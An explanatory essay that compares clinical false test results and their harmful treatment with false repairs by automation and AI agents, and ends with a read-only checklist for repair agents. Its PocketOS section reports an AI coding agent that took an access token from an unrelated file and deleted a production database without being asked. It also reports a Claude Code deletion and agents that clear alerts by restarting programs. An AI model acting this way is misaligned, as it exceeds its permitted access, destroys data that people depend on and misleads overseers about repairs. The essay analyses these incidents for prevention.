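Pregnancy tests detect the hormone hCG, which is also a marker for choriocarcinoma, a rare and fast-growing cancer that arises from placental tissue. In *The Lancet* in 2000, Rotmensch and Cole studied 12 women whose doctors had diagnosed this cancer because their hCG tests stayed positive although they were not pregnant. Most had undergone surgery, chemotherapy or both, but their hCG levels had not fallen significantly.

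All 12 diagnoses were wrong. Rotmensch and Cole got positive hCG results from the women's blood but not from their urine, and different manufacturers' tests gave widely different values. If the tests had been measuring real hCG, diluting the samples would have lowered the results in proportion, but it did not. Antibodies in the blood were interfering with the tests. These antibodies are too large to pass into urine, so Rotmensch and Cole wanted a urine test to become compulsory before treatment. The women's doctors stopped all further therapy.

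*The Lancet* study has no comparison group, but several independent checks agreed for every woman, which is enough to show that the diagnoses were false. The study cannot show how often a false hCG result leads to treatment. *A phantom human chorionic gonadotropin in the case of molar pregnancy* cites a larger series, in which 62 of 83 people with false positives had unnecessary chemotherapy or a hysterectomy (removal of the womb). That 75% share is probably higher than the share among all false positives, because a false result that a doctor quickly dismisses is less likely to end up in a study.

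The case of Jennifer Rufer, who was 25 in 1998, shows how repetition can make doctors more confident in a wrong result. Cowan reports in *Painful Consequences* (CBS News) that her doctor at the University of Washington used the same company's hCG test 44 times and always got the same answer. He began treating her for cancer before trying a different test. She had eight months of chemotherapy and six operations, in which surgeons removed her womb and part of a lung. A doctor at Yale used a different test, and it was negative. Even if many of the 44 tests used fresh samples, her antibodies would have been in all of them.

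Rufer sued the university and Abbott Laboratories, the maker of the test, and a jury held them equally responsible and awarded $16.2 million. *Rufer v. Abbott Laboratories* (Fairhurst, 2005), the Washington Supreme Court's opinion on a later appeal, describes the surgery and chemotherapy as not "medically warranted". The university disagreed with the jury. In *The Rufer Verdict* (University of Washington, 2001), its acting head of obstetrics argued that the doctors had acted to save her from a cancer that can be fatal but is curable when treated early, and that Abbott should have warned them about false positives. The need for early treatment is a reasonable argument for not waiting long, but a weaker one for relying on one test, because a urine test or another company's blood test would have taken little time compared with months of chemotherapy.

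*Falsely elevated human chorionic gonadotropin leading to unnecessary therapy* (2001) describes an 18-year-old whose hCG stayed high after doctors scraped the lining of her womb and gave her three courses of methotrexate, a chemotherapy drug. Her urine test was negative, and so was a blood test at another laboratory. As with the 91-year-old's potassium, treatment could not remove the cause of the result.

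### Insulin given on false glucose readings

Some bedside glucose meters used test strips with an enzyme, GDH-PQQ, that reacted with certain other sugars, including maltose, as well as glucose. Some antibody infusions contain maltose, and the body also makes it from icodextrin, an ingredient of one dialysis fluid. In these patients the strips gave glucose readings that were too high, while hospital laboratory methods were unaffected.

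*Fatal Iatrogenic Hypoglycemia* (Gaines, Pierce and Bernhardt) describes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigation of one such death. An 86-year-old man with diabetes was in hospital with a severe infection. Until noon on his fourth day, his meter readings closely matched the laboratory's. He then began receiving an antibody product that contained maltose. At 9 that evening the meter read about 420 mg/dL, and staff gave him 20 units of insulin. At 11 it read about 535, and they started a continuous insulin infusion, raising it over the next day to as much as 24 units an hour.

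He became less and less responsive, and by 7:30 the next evening he did not respond at all. At 9 the meter showed about 115, which is near normal, while a laboratory test at the same time showed about 13, low enough to destroy brain tissue. Staff gave him sugar and paused the insulin but continued the antibody infusion. He never woke up, and he died on his 65th day in hospital after doctors withdrew life support.

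His readings first rose, so staff gave more insulin, and then fell to a value that suggested the treatment was working. The insulin was lowering his real glucose while the maltose kept the reading up. The meter's earlier agreement with the laboratory was real, but it ended when the infusion began.

By 2009 the FDA had 13 reports of deaths in which other sugars had interfered with these strips. The US Department of Veterans Affairs attached the FDA's notice to an alert to its hospitals, *Glucose Monitoring Test Strips* (2009). According to the notice, all 13 people died in healthcare facilities, and ten were on the icodextrin dialysis fluid. In one patient, the strip read 200 mg/dL and the laboratory measured 19 mg/dL. Six of the deaths had occurred since 2008, although the FDA had been issuing warnings since at least 2005. The notice advised healthcare facilities to avoid the strips altogether,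 and never to use them on patients who were receiving the interfering products or whose medications the staff could not determine.

Falsely low glucose readings can also be dangerous, because a person who trusts one may eat sugar or skip insulin they need. Black Enterprise reports a later FDA warning about Abbott glucose monitors that gave such readings, a problem linked to seven deaths and more than 700 serious injuries worldwide.

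### How often treatment causes harm

Case reports are good evidence of how treating a spurious result can injure someone, because they give the order of events and sometimes a second measurement that exposes the error. But doctors tend to publish unusual or dramatic cases, so counting case reports does not show how common the harm is. Case reports also do not always prove that the treatment caused the injury, as with the 91-year-old's racing heart.

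Voluntary reports cover more patients but miss many events, because somebody has to recognize that a result was false, connect it to the harm and file a report. A death from low glucose in a very sick patient may look like a death from the illness. Gaines and colleagues found seven cases of harm from maltose in antibody products, two of them fatal, but could not estimate a rate because they did not know how many cases had gone unreported or how many patients had received the products.

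The chance that a spurious result causes harm is the chance that a doctor treats it multiplied by the chance that the treatment does harm. Onuigbo and Ross cite an Israeli study of patients with chronic lymphocytic leukemia. Of 49 cases of pseudohyperkalemia, doctors treated 17 (35%), and six of those 17 patients (also 35%) developed significantly low potassium. That is 12% of all the spurious results, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 5% to 25%. Only four of the 49 cases were identified as pseudohyperkalemia in the patients' charts, so a search for recorded diagnoses would have missed most of them.

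The 12% applies to one test in one disease, and it counts a low potassium level as harm even if the patient was not injured. It should not be applied to the many false potassium results in a general emergency department, where the patients and the usual causes of error are different. These sources give no comparable figure for transfusions, hCG or glucose. They also leave out patients harmed because a doctor waited to confirm a true result, so they cannot show on their own how long it is safe to wait.

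## Spurious readings in computer systems and the repairs made on them

A false remediation is a repair that fails or makes things worse, including a repair for a fault that does not exist. It corresponds to treating a patient for a spurious result. Some of the best-documented examples come from the AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025. Conventional automation made those repairs by following fixed rules. AI agents have since made destructive repairs too, but the public evidence about them is more limited.

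### The AWS outage

The problem began in DNS, which translates names into network addresses. According to AWS, two programs keep the DNS records of its DynamoDB database service up to date. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers that should receive traffic, and the Enactor applies it. Three copies of the Enactor run independently so that one can continue if another fails.

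Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Late on October 19, one Enactor made this check and then ran into unusual delays. While it kept retrying, the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the latest one and began deleting plans that were many generations old. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached the entry for the database's main name in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan because of its age, although it was now in use. At 11:48 PM Pacific time, every network address behind the main name disappeared from the directory.

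The check on the plan's age was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor relied on it. Measurements of a blood sample become unreliable in a similar way if the sample stands too long first. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 AM.

Meanwhile, the missing addresses caused false readings in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 checks the physical machines that host those servers every few minutes. The checks needed the database, so they failed, even though the virtual servers already running were unaffected. EC2 does not place new servers on a machine that has gone too long without a successful check, so when the database came back, customers who asked for new servers got "insufficient capacity" errors, although the machines were still there.

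The resulting backlog delayed the network settings of new servers, which caused the false health-check failures described at the start. Connection errors began at 5:30 AM. AWS's monitoring detected them at 6:52, and engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

Healthy load balancers could return to service as soon as the failover stopped, but other removals were harder to undo. From 7:04 AM, the failed checks also caused automation to terminate servers that supported Lambda, a service that runs customers' code. AWS was still having trouble launching new servers, so it could not quickly replace the terminated ones, and Lambda lacked capacity until 11:27.

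In Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, the reading was correct but the repair was unsuitable. Login credentials on some groups of machines had expired, so automation tried to replace the machines, but the replacements could not start. The affected groups stayed in a "modifying" state, in which they could not answer queries. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on October 21, more than 25 hours after the DNS records were corrected.

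The customer support site locked out legitimate users because its designers had prepared for failed requests but not for invalid responses. Customers could not open, view or update support cases until 2:40 AM. A failed request produces an error, but an invalid response may not, so a program that handles only errors will act on the invalid response.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software, mainly for car rental companies. In late April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depended on. Most of the public evidence comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

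The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company, Railway, that held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

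Sources disagree on the date of the deletion. Crane's post places it on a Friday, the day after an announcement Railway made on April 23, which would be April 24. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. A news article reproduced in the database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25", although April 25 was a Saturday.

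Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's system carried out the deletion at once. The same action on Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo it, and the company has since extended that delay to commands sent by programs.

The two accounts differ on the backups and the token. About a day after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane complained that Railway's tokens gave access to everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Both sides have a commercial interest in their versions, but neither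 disputes what the agent did.

Neither account gives reason to doubt that the credential mismatch was real, so this was not a false alarm. The agent misdiagnosed the problem, since deleting a volume does not fix mismatched credentials, and it also misidentified its target. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behavior, but this one fits the command it sent.

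The distinction affects which check would have helped. Rechecking the credentials would probably have shown the same mismatch. The volume's contents needed confirming, much as a nurse giving a transfusion has to confirm the patient's identity as well as the hemoglobin.

### Two less clear cases

Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes a similar deletion in March 2026. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure that the platform shared. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake, and when it tried to remove them, it also deleted the platform's production database. AWS restored the data within 24 hours.

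Here the agent was repairing a real problem that it had created, and the error was again about what the repair would affect. Grigorev blamed his own decision to delegate destructive commands. His later precautions included more backups, daily restore tests, and deletion protection, but no change to the agent.

In the other case, a person acted on a tool's advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), also from March, cited a Financial Times report of four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week and linked them to the company's AI initiatives. Amazon disputes this, but acknowledges that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It says the cause was unrelated to AI because its systems had allowed one team's mistake to spread too far.

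That explains why the damage was large, but the bad advice still came from an old page. Amazon does not say what the engineer was trying to do, so the case shows an action based on stale information, but that action may not have been a repair.

### Where the errors enter

The steps of laboratory testing help to sort these cases, because they show what went wrong before anybody, or any program, chose a repair.

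AWS's false health-check failures were collection errors, since the checker had no working path to the machine. Collection can also fail without any visible error. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of faults in simulated cloud systems. They altered one of the agent's tools for reading logs or metrics so that it returned empty text without raising an error. The agent's success rate fell from 50% to 40% at detecting faults and from 22.2% to 11.1% at locating them. The agent ran on gpt-oss:120b, a fairly weak open model, so better models may do better. But even a strong model can't tell from an empty log alone whether the service is quiet or the tool is broken.

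None of the incidents is a clear measurement error, but an experiment provides one. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a simulated online shop after a fault had cut off its inventory service. Two statistical methods scored each metric by how far it had moved from its usual range, but gave high scores only to metrics that rose. Traffic to the inventory service had fallen to zero, so its request count ranked second to last among 373 metrics. The count was accurate, but the scoring formula hid its importance. This is closer to a low potassium result that hemolysis has raised into the normal range than to a false alarm.

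One of the AI agents in that experiment misinterpreted the same fault. Its program followed a fixed procedure that never read the logs, and it wrongly identified the shopping-cart service as the cause. The cart service was failing only because it could not reach the inventory service. The cart service's logs showed this clearly, with connection refusals rising from 43 before the fault to 609 during it.

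Agents can also misinterpret faults when they have the logs. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) made a disk return occasional read errors. Every agent they tested blamed the application's error-handling code, and none suggested examining the disk. In an example from *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), an agent found the right time window for a slowdown but blamed the counter with the largest jump, which was a downstream symptom. The size of a reading was also a poor guide in Basel, where true and false potassium results had the same median.

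| Where the error enters | What happened | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Health checks failed because the checker had no network path | The load balancers were healthy |
| Collection | Checks on physical machines failed because they needed a missing database | The virtual servers were still running |
| Transport (delay) | A program relied on an old check and applied an old plan | A newer plan was already in place |
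| Transport (delay) | An AI tool drew advice from a wiki page | The page was out of date |
| Identity | An agent deleted a volume as if it belonged to staging | The volume held production data |
| Measurement | A formula gave high scores only to rising metrics | The faulty service had stopped receiving traffic |
| Interpretation | Agents blamed an application's code | The disk was returning errors |

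The table omits the invalid responses that locked users out of AWS's support site because AWS does not explain what made them invalid. Several of the computing errors occurred before the measurement, as most recorded laboratory errors do, but the table can't show which kind of error is most common because it covers a handful of publicized failures and constructed tests rather than a sample of everyday operations.

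### How accurately agents diagnose real faults

Benchmarks give better numbers than incident reports because researchers create the faults and know the right answers. The best results range from 51% to 89%, largely because the tests define success differently.

| Test and date of results | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RCAtlas, October 2026 | The first answer names a true cause | 89% |
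| ITBench-AA, November 2026 | The answer names every cause, with a lower score for wrong extras | 56% |
| SREGym, May 2026 | The written diagnosis passes a nine-question checklist | 73% |
| OpenRCA and RCAEval, August 2026 | The first answer is correct | 51% |

Bi and colleagues assembled RCAtlas, a collection of 90 cases from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA, RCAEval and ITBench. The general coding agent Codex named a true cause first in about 87% of cases when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Extra reasoning raised one run with Sol to 88.9%, at about 26 cents and less than five minutes per case. Agents that other researchers had designed for this task averaged only 16% to 53% on cheaper models. Bi and colleagues did not test Anthropic's strongest models, so scores above 89% may be possible.

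Real incidents may be harder, however. Bi and colleagues kept 348 of the 542 cases they screened. They excluded cases in which they found no trace of the fault in the data, several faults occurred at once, or trouble was already present. An engineer on call can't exclude such cases. Results also depended on the model's strength. With the weakest model, Codex's first answer was correct in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in three identical runs, whereas its results with Sol varied by about one percentage point.

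Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses a stricter score for its 59 tasks. A model gets zero for any attempt in which it misses a true cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so a model that names the only true cause and one component that isn't a cause gets 50%. The best score was 47% in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first, at 56.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

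That penalty is relevant to repair agents because an agent might needlessly restart or replace any extra component on the list.

Scores on OpenRCA, which uses recorded telemetry, have been lower. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, general coding agents averaged 36.1% across OpenRCA and RCAEval, and the best, on GPT-5.5, reached 51.2%. Newer models probably explain part of the gap between these results and those on RCAtlas, and case screening may explain more of it. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted the failures into twelve types. The main types appeared in both weaker and stronger models, and better instructions alone did not remove them.

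The 22.2% result on AIOpsLab in the experiment with the altered tool is a poor guide to current ability because the model was weak. Clark and colleagues included 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench in SREGym, and Codex on GPT-5.4 diagnosed 76.5% of them correctly. It diagnosed only 25.6% correctly on 13 problems of new kinds, such as hardware faults and self-sustaining overloads.

A correct answer may also rest on poor evidence. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding from work on a newer version of OpenRCA that many correct identifications had no proper support in the data. An agent that guesses correctly gets full marks on most benchmarks, but a correct guess gives an engineer little reason to trust the agent's next answer.

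### False alerts and distractions

The diagnostic benchmarks provide no equivalent of the laboratory error rates, either for all results or for abnormal ones. Every case in RCAtlas, ITBench-AA and SREGym starts from a real fault, which is like testing doctors only on patients known to be ill. Their scores measure how often an agent finds the cause of a real fault, but not how often it would invent a cause when nothing is wrong.

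The only direct evidence of a false alarm among these studies comes from *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product. An AI agent working from raw telemetry reported an incident on a system that had no fault. When the agent was also given the vendor software's finding of no active cause, it no longer reported an incident. This shows that agents can report faults that do not exist, but it gives no usable false-alarm rate, and the vendor had a commercial reason to publish it.

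An agent that diagnoses real faults accurately can still make many wrong diagnoses if some alerts are false. Suppose that 35% of alerts were false, as with the potassium results in Basel, and that the agent named a cause for every alert. With 87% accuracy on the real faults, it would be right for 0.65 × 0.87, or 57%, of all alerts. The 35% is an illustration, and the true share could be far lower or higher and would differ between companies.

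In SREGym, Clark and colleagues accompanied real faults with brief, irrelevant problems that cleared up without help, such as a program that crashed and restarted. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and Codex's from 70.0% to 59.3%. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. In several cases they found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance they were investigating. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) likewise found that fixating on an early idea and choosing evidence arbitrarily strongly predicted a wrong diagnosis.

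Alerts become harder to interpret when faults overlap. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents looked after a running system for about 90 minutes while some 60 faults came and went, with around six usually active at once. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault. An agent could easily match such an alert to the wrong fault, even when the alert was real.

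### What the repairs achieved

A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was right. In SREGym, agents that had misdiagnosed a fault still fixed it 22% to 62% of the time. Some applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and others kept trying until the system recovered. Without added disturbances, one agent averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, and each extra attempt is another change to a live system.

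An alert that stops is even weaker evidence. Clark and colleagues point out that for 8 of 18 repair problems in the original ITBench, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting programs without fixing the defect. Similarly, a drug lowered the potassium result of the woman with the bone marrow cancer, so it appeared to be treating a real excess.

The results from SRE-Marathon are much worse. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and the best overall score was 41.3 out of 100, earned mostly by grouping alerts and locating faults. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and agents had less than two minutes per turn. Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Stronger models with more time would probably repair more.

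As a rough measure of misdirected repairs, Tian and colleagues counted actions in the same study on services that the fault could not have affected. These made up 22% of one simple agent's actions with one model and 35% with the other, while several methods had none.

In 7 of 19 combinations of method and model, users fared worse than in a comparison run with no intervention. The worst combination had 50% more degraded traffic than the comparison run, although the same method on the other model had 6% less. Small differences may be due to chance, because a method that apparently made no changes still did 1% to 7% better than the comparison run. The 50% increase is harder to attribute to chance, and the method involved had not repaired any faults.

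## Checking the sample and the data before acting

Before a laboratory releases a result, it checks the label, the condition of the sample, the other results from the same tube and the patient's earlier results. These checks take little effort because they need no new blood. A repair agent can make similar checks by reading data, without changing anything.

### The label and the condition of the sample

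Staff or scanners first match the tube to the order. Even when the barcode matches, the tube may contain another patient's blood, an error laboratories call "wrong blood in tube". *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the rate at about 1 in 1,000 samples, and probably higher because staff underreport it. Inspecting the sample's condition will not reveal the error, because the sample may be fresh, full and free of clots.

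Most large analyzers check for hemolysis by shining light through the sample. *Time as a significant factor in the release of potassium* describes one that compares how much light the sample absorbs at 570 and 600 nanometers. Hemoglobin from burst red cells absorbs much more light at 570, so the difference indicates how much hemoglobin has leaked into the fluid, which the analyzer reports as a hemolysis index.

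Bursting just 1% of the red cells in a blood sample can raise its potassium reading enough to make a normal result look high. *A Reference chart for clinical biochemical tests of hemolyzed serum samples* estimates the rise at 1.5 mmol/L, but 0.8 to 1.2 is more likely. The estimate treats the burst cells as 1% of the serum's volume, although red cells fill less than half of the blood. It also assumes 150 mmol/L of potassium inside the cells, whereas *Determination of the Optimal Wavelength of the Hemolysis Index Measurement* gives a concentration 22.7 times that outside, or about 100.

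Each test has its own cut-off for free hemoglobin in the sample. Rico Ríos, Bransfield and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of providing biochemistry results in a patient with Evans syndrome*, list the limits for one manufacturer's analyzer. Potassium results become unreliable at 0.5 g/L, sodium at 2 g/L, and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) only above 5 g/L. Above the cut-off, their laboratory's software replaced the result with "sample hemolyzed".

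Other laboratories are less strict. The hospital in *Does Pneumatic Tube System Transport Contribute to Hemolysis in ED Blood Samples?* rejected only grossly hemolyzed samples, about 3% of those studied. It reported results with a warning for the 10% with mild hemolysis. *Interferograms plotted with reference change value (RCV)* proposes reporting potassium without comment when free hemoglobin is below 0.2 g/L, adding a comment up to 1.6 g/L and rejecting the sample above that.

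The two rejection limits for potassium, 0.5 and 1.6 g/L, allow very different errors. A liter of red cells contains roughly 330 g of hemoglobin and 100 to 150 mmol of potassium, so the first limit corresponds to an error of about 0.2 mmol/L and the second to 0.5 to 0.7 mmol/L. With an error of 0.2, a result of 5.1 might not really be high, but the meaning of a 7.1 would hardly change.

Automatic blocking can also hide true results. Rico Ríos and colleagues treated a 40-year-old woman whose immune system was destroying red cells inside her body, so every new sample was hemolyzed, however carefully it was drawn. By her sixth day in hospital, the doctors suspected kidney failure, but the software was withholding her creatinine results. The laboratory later concluded that her creatinine had risen about fivefold by day five. On day nine, staff introduced a procedure that released more of her results,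 some as approximate values, and the share withheld fell from 51% to 13%. She began dialysis on day 12 and died of complications on day 26. The case report does not attribute her death to the missing results. Fewer than 2% of hemolyzed samples come from patients like her, but a rule that only blocks results is dangerous for them.

Analyzers also flag clots, short samples and clumped platelets. A flag is useful only if it leads the laboratory to hold the result. In the leukemia case described earlier, the laboratory released the platelet count despite the flag.

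### Agreement with the other results

Some values are impossible whatever the patient's illness, like the potassium of 29.9 in Basel. More often, a value is possible in itself but doesn't fit the others from the same tube. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules that a Turkish university hospital uses to catch these combinations. The rule for detecting EDTA, a tube additive, holds any potassium result above 7 mmol/L if calcium is below 8 mg/dL, magnesium is below 1.2 mg/dL or alkaline phosphatase is below 50 units per liter. EDTA lowers these three results because it binds calcium, magnesium and the zinc that alkaline phosphatase needs to work.

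Another rule flags a sample as delayed when glucose is below 40 mg/dL, potassium is above 6 and the hemolysis index is low. The low index rules out hemolysis as the cause of the high potassium.

These rules miss mild errors, such as EDTA contamination that raises potassium only to 6.5, and can miss errors with unusual causes. *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia* describes a woman in her 70s whose clinic potassium results ranged from 4.5 to 9.7 over several years. She had an inherited condition in which red cells leak potassium when they cool, and her results rose in the cold months. The cells did not burst, so an enzyme used to detect hemolysis stayed normal. A hospital that tested her blood within an hour of collection got 3.7. Comparing tests can expose an error with a known pattern, but the absence of such a pattern doesn't prove that the result is correct.

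### The delta check

A delta check flags a result that differs too much from the patient's previous one. To set the limit, a laboratory needs to know how much two results from a stable patient normally differ. The reference change value, or RCV, gives this as a percentage:

RCV = √2 × z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV stands for coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. CV_A is the analytical variation, or how much results differ when the laboratory measures the same material repeatedly. CV_I is the natural variation within one healthy person over time. The formula includes √2 because both the old and the new result vary. z sets the confidence level, and at 1.96 about 5% of stable patients will exceed the limit by chance.

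Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, use a CV_A of 1.4% and a CV_I of 4.6% for potassium:

RCV = 1.414 × 1.96 × √(1.4² + 4.6²) = 13.3%

Çinpolat's hospital triggers an alert when a patient's potassium differs from their last result by more than 14.4%. If the last result was 4.2, a new one above about 4.8 or below about 3.6 would trigger it. The limit depends on the estimate of natural variation within a person (CV_I). *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) gives a CV_I of 3.9%, which would lower the limit to 11.5%.

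Hospital patients are rarely stable, so these limits produce many alerts. When Hong and colleagues applied the 13.3% limit to inpatients, it flagged 18% of potassium results. Raising z to 2.58, for 99% confidence, still flagged 9.3%. Their hospital's own rule, a change of 1.2 mmol/L, flagged 1.8%. That rule saves work but would miss a false rise from 4.2 to 5.3 mmol/L.

The best evidence on what delta alerts detect comes from *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017). The 49 laboratories in the study recorded 4,505 occasions when one or more results triggered an alert. Staff found a testing problem on 234 of them, or about 5%. Most of these problems were interference (mainly hemolysis), contamination or clotting; 12 were mislabeled samples and 5 were analytical errors. The other 95% or so were false alarms in the sense that staff found no testing problem, although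 many reflected real changes in the patient. Ford (2015), reporting on the same study, gives a median of three alerts per 1,000 tests, so a typical laboratory would investigate fewer than three false alarms per 1,000 tests.

Staff found a problem in 14% of the potassium alerts they investigated, which was above average, and in 2.5% of the creatinine alerts. The laboratories probably missed some errors because they took no action on roughly a quarter of alerts. They also checked the current sample 36 times as often as the previous one, even though the previous sample was at fault in 24% of the problems they found. A falsely low previous result makes a normal new one look like a sudden rise.

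Delta checks are poor at finding swapped samples, their original purpose. Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, took about 8,000 pairs of results from hospital patients in Calgary and deliberately swapped 1% of them. A 20% limit for potassium caught only 18.6% of the swaps and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the other pairs. If 1 sample in 1,000 is swapped, the share of alerts that point to a real swap is

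(0.001 × 0.186) / (0.001 × 0.186 + 0.999 × 0.064) = 0.3%

Ovens and Naugler give a higher figure, 12%, but they combined the best detection rate of one check with the lowest false-alarm rate of another. No single check they tested achieved both.

Potassium is poor at revealing swapped samples because most people have similar levels, so another person's result often looks normal for the patient. Creatinine differs more from person to person. The best creatinine rule caught 83% of the swaps, but it also flagged half of the correct pairs.

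A delta check can't distinguish an error from a sudden illness, since both produce a large change. Astles, Johnson and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of Delta Checks in the Medical Laboratory* that in several studies most alerts came from changes in the patient's condition. A delta check also misses an error that repeats. The woman with the bone marrow cancer had slightly high potassium results for five years, each similar to the last.

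If delta checks start failing for many patients at once, the cause may be the analyzer rather than the patients. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* tests a method that tracks the share of failed checks and raises an alarm when that share is outside its limits three times in a row.

### Releasing results automatically

Large laboratories run these checks in software, a practice called autoverification. Çinpolat's hospital applies all its rules at once. The software releases a result only if it passes every rule. Otherwise, it holds the result for a specialist and shows which rule the result broke. A held result stays with a person even if a repeat test looks normal.

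The system released 71% of individual results, but it released all the results for only 21% of tubes, because one held result leaves a tube incomplete. The median time to a verified result fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones. The share of results that missed the laboratory's time target fell only from 6.4% to 5.8%.

The hospital compared about 1.3 million results with its rules over roughly six months before relying on the software. Rimac and colleagues recommend testing such software with missing results, absurd values and values exactly at each limit. They also want the software to stop releasing results when quality-control samples fail, and staff to be able to halt it at any moment.

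It is harder to show that the released results are correct. In the trial stage of *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 specimens that had passed and found no mistakes. With only 151 reviewed, the true error rate could be as high as 2%. The reviewers could also have missed a swapped specimen with plausible values.

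Autoverification software handles results that need no action and passes critical values to a person, which is almost the reverse of what people want from a repair agent. Its success supports automating the checks, but is little evidence about whether software should act on the abnormal results.

### A read-only checklist for a repair agent

The following checklist adapts the laboratory checks to computer systems, using only steps that read data. It is based on the analogy and the incidents described earlier rather than on a trial.

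| Order | Question | What the agent reads | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this the right system and environment? | The machine's unique identifier and its entry in the inventory | Patient identity and label |
| 2 | How old is the reading? | The time of measurement | Collection time |
| 3 | Is any data missing? | Gaps, empty logs, machines that sent nothing | Short or clotted sample |
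| 4 | Is the monitor healthy? | Its results for a machine in a known state | Quality-control sample |
| 5 | Does the change exceed normal variation? | Earlier readings from comparable times | Delta check |
| 6 | Do related signals agree? | Customer requests, errors, processor load | Other tests from the same tube |
| 7 | Did anything change recently? | Records of updates and settings | Recent treatment or transfusion |

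The agent should first confirm the identity of both the machine that raised the alert and the one it intends to change, because every later result is useless if it comes from the wrong machine. Checking the machine it intends to change might have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

The agent needs to check a reading's age again immediately before any repair, since the delayed program at AWS relied on a check that was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the program acted. The agent must also distinguish a reading of zero from a missing reading, such as the empty text that the altered tool returned in the AIOpsLab experiment.

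The agent can best test the monitor on two controls, one machine known to be healthy and one deliberately broken. A monitor that reports every machine as healthy would pass a test on the healthy machine alone.

The delta check needs a stricter limit in computing because agents watch so many signals. With 373 metrics, as in Bi and colleagues' simulated shop, a 95% limit would flag about 19 of them at any moment even if nothing was wrong. Traffic rises and falls with the time of day, so a fair comparison uses the same hour on similar days. The historical data must come from a period when the system worked, or the agent will treat a long-standing fault as normal.

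Suppose an alert at 14:05 reports that six of the eight servers behind an online shop's checkout have failed their health checks. The standard repair is to replace them. The agent finds that the identifiers match the production inventory and that the readings are 20 seconds old. The readings have no gaps, but all six failures are timeouts, meaning the checker received no answer from the servers. The agent then looks at the checker's results for a control server known to be healthy. That server has also failed its check, as have servers from two unrelated services.

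Six failures are far outside normal variation, because usually no more than one server fails at a time. But the order rate, a related signal, is normal. Customers are completing 395 orders a minute, against an average of 400 for that hour with a standard deviation of 15. Two such readings would normally differ by up to 1.414 × 1.96 × 15, or about 42 orders, so a difference of 5 is well within normal variation. The change records also show that somebody altered a firewall rule on the checker's network at 14:01.

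The agent should postpone the replacement and send an engineer the readings, the failed checks and the firewall change. Replacing six working servers could cause the outage that the alert described.

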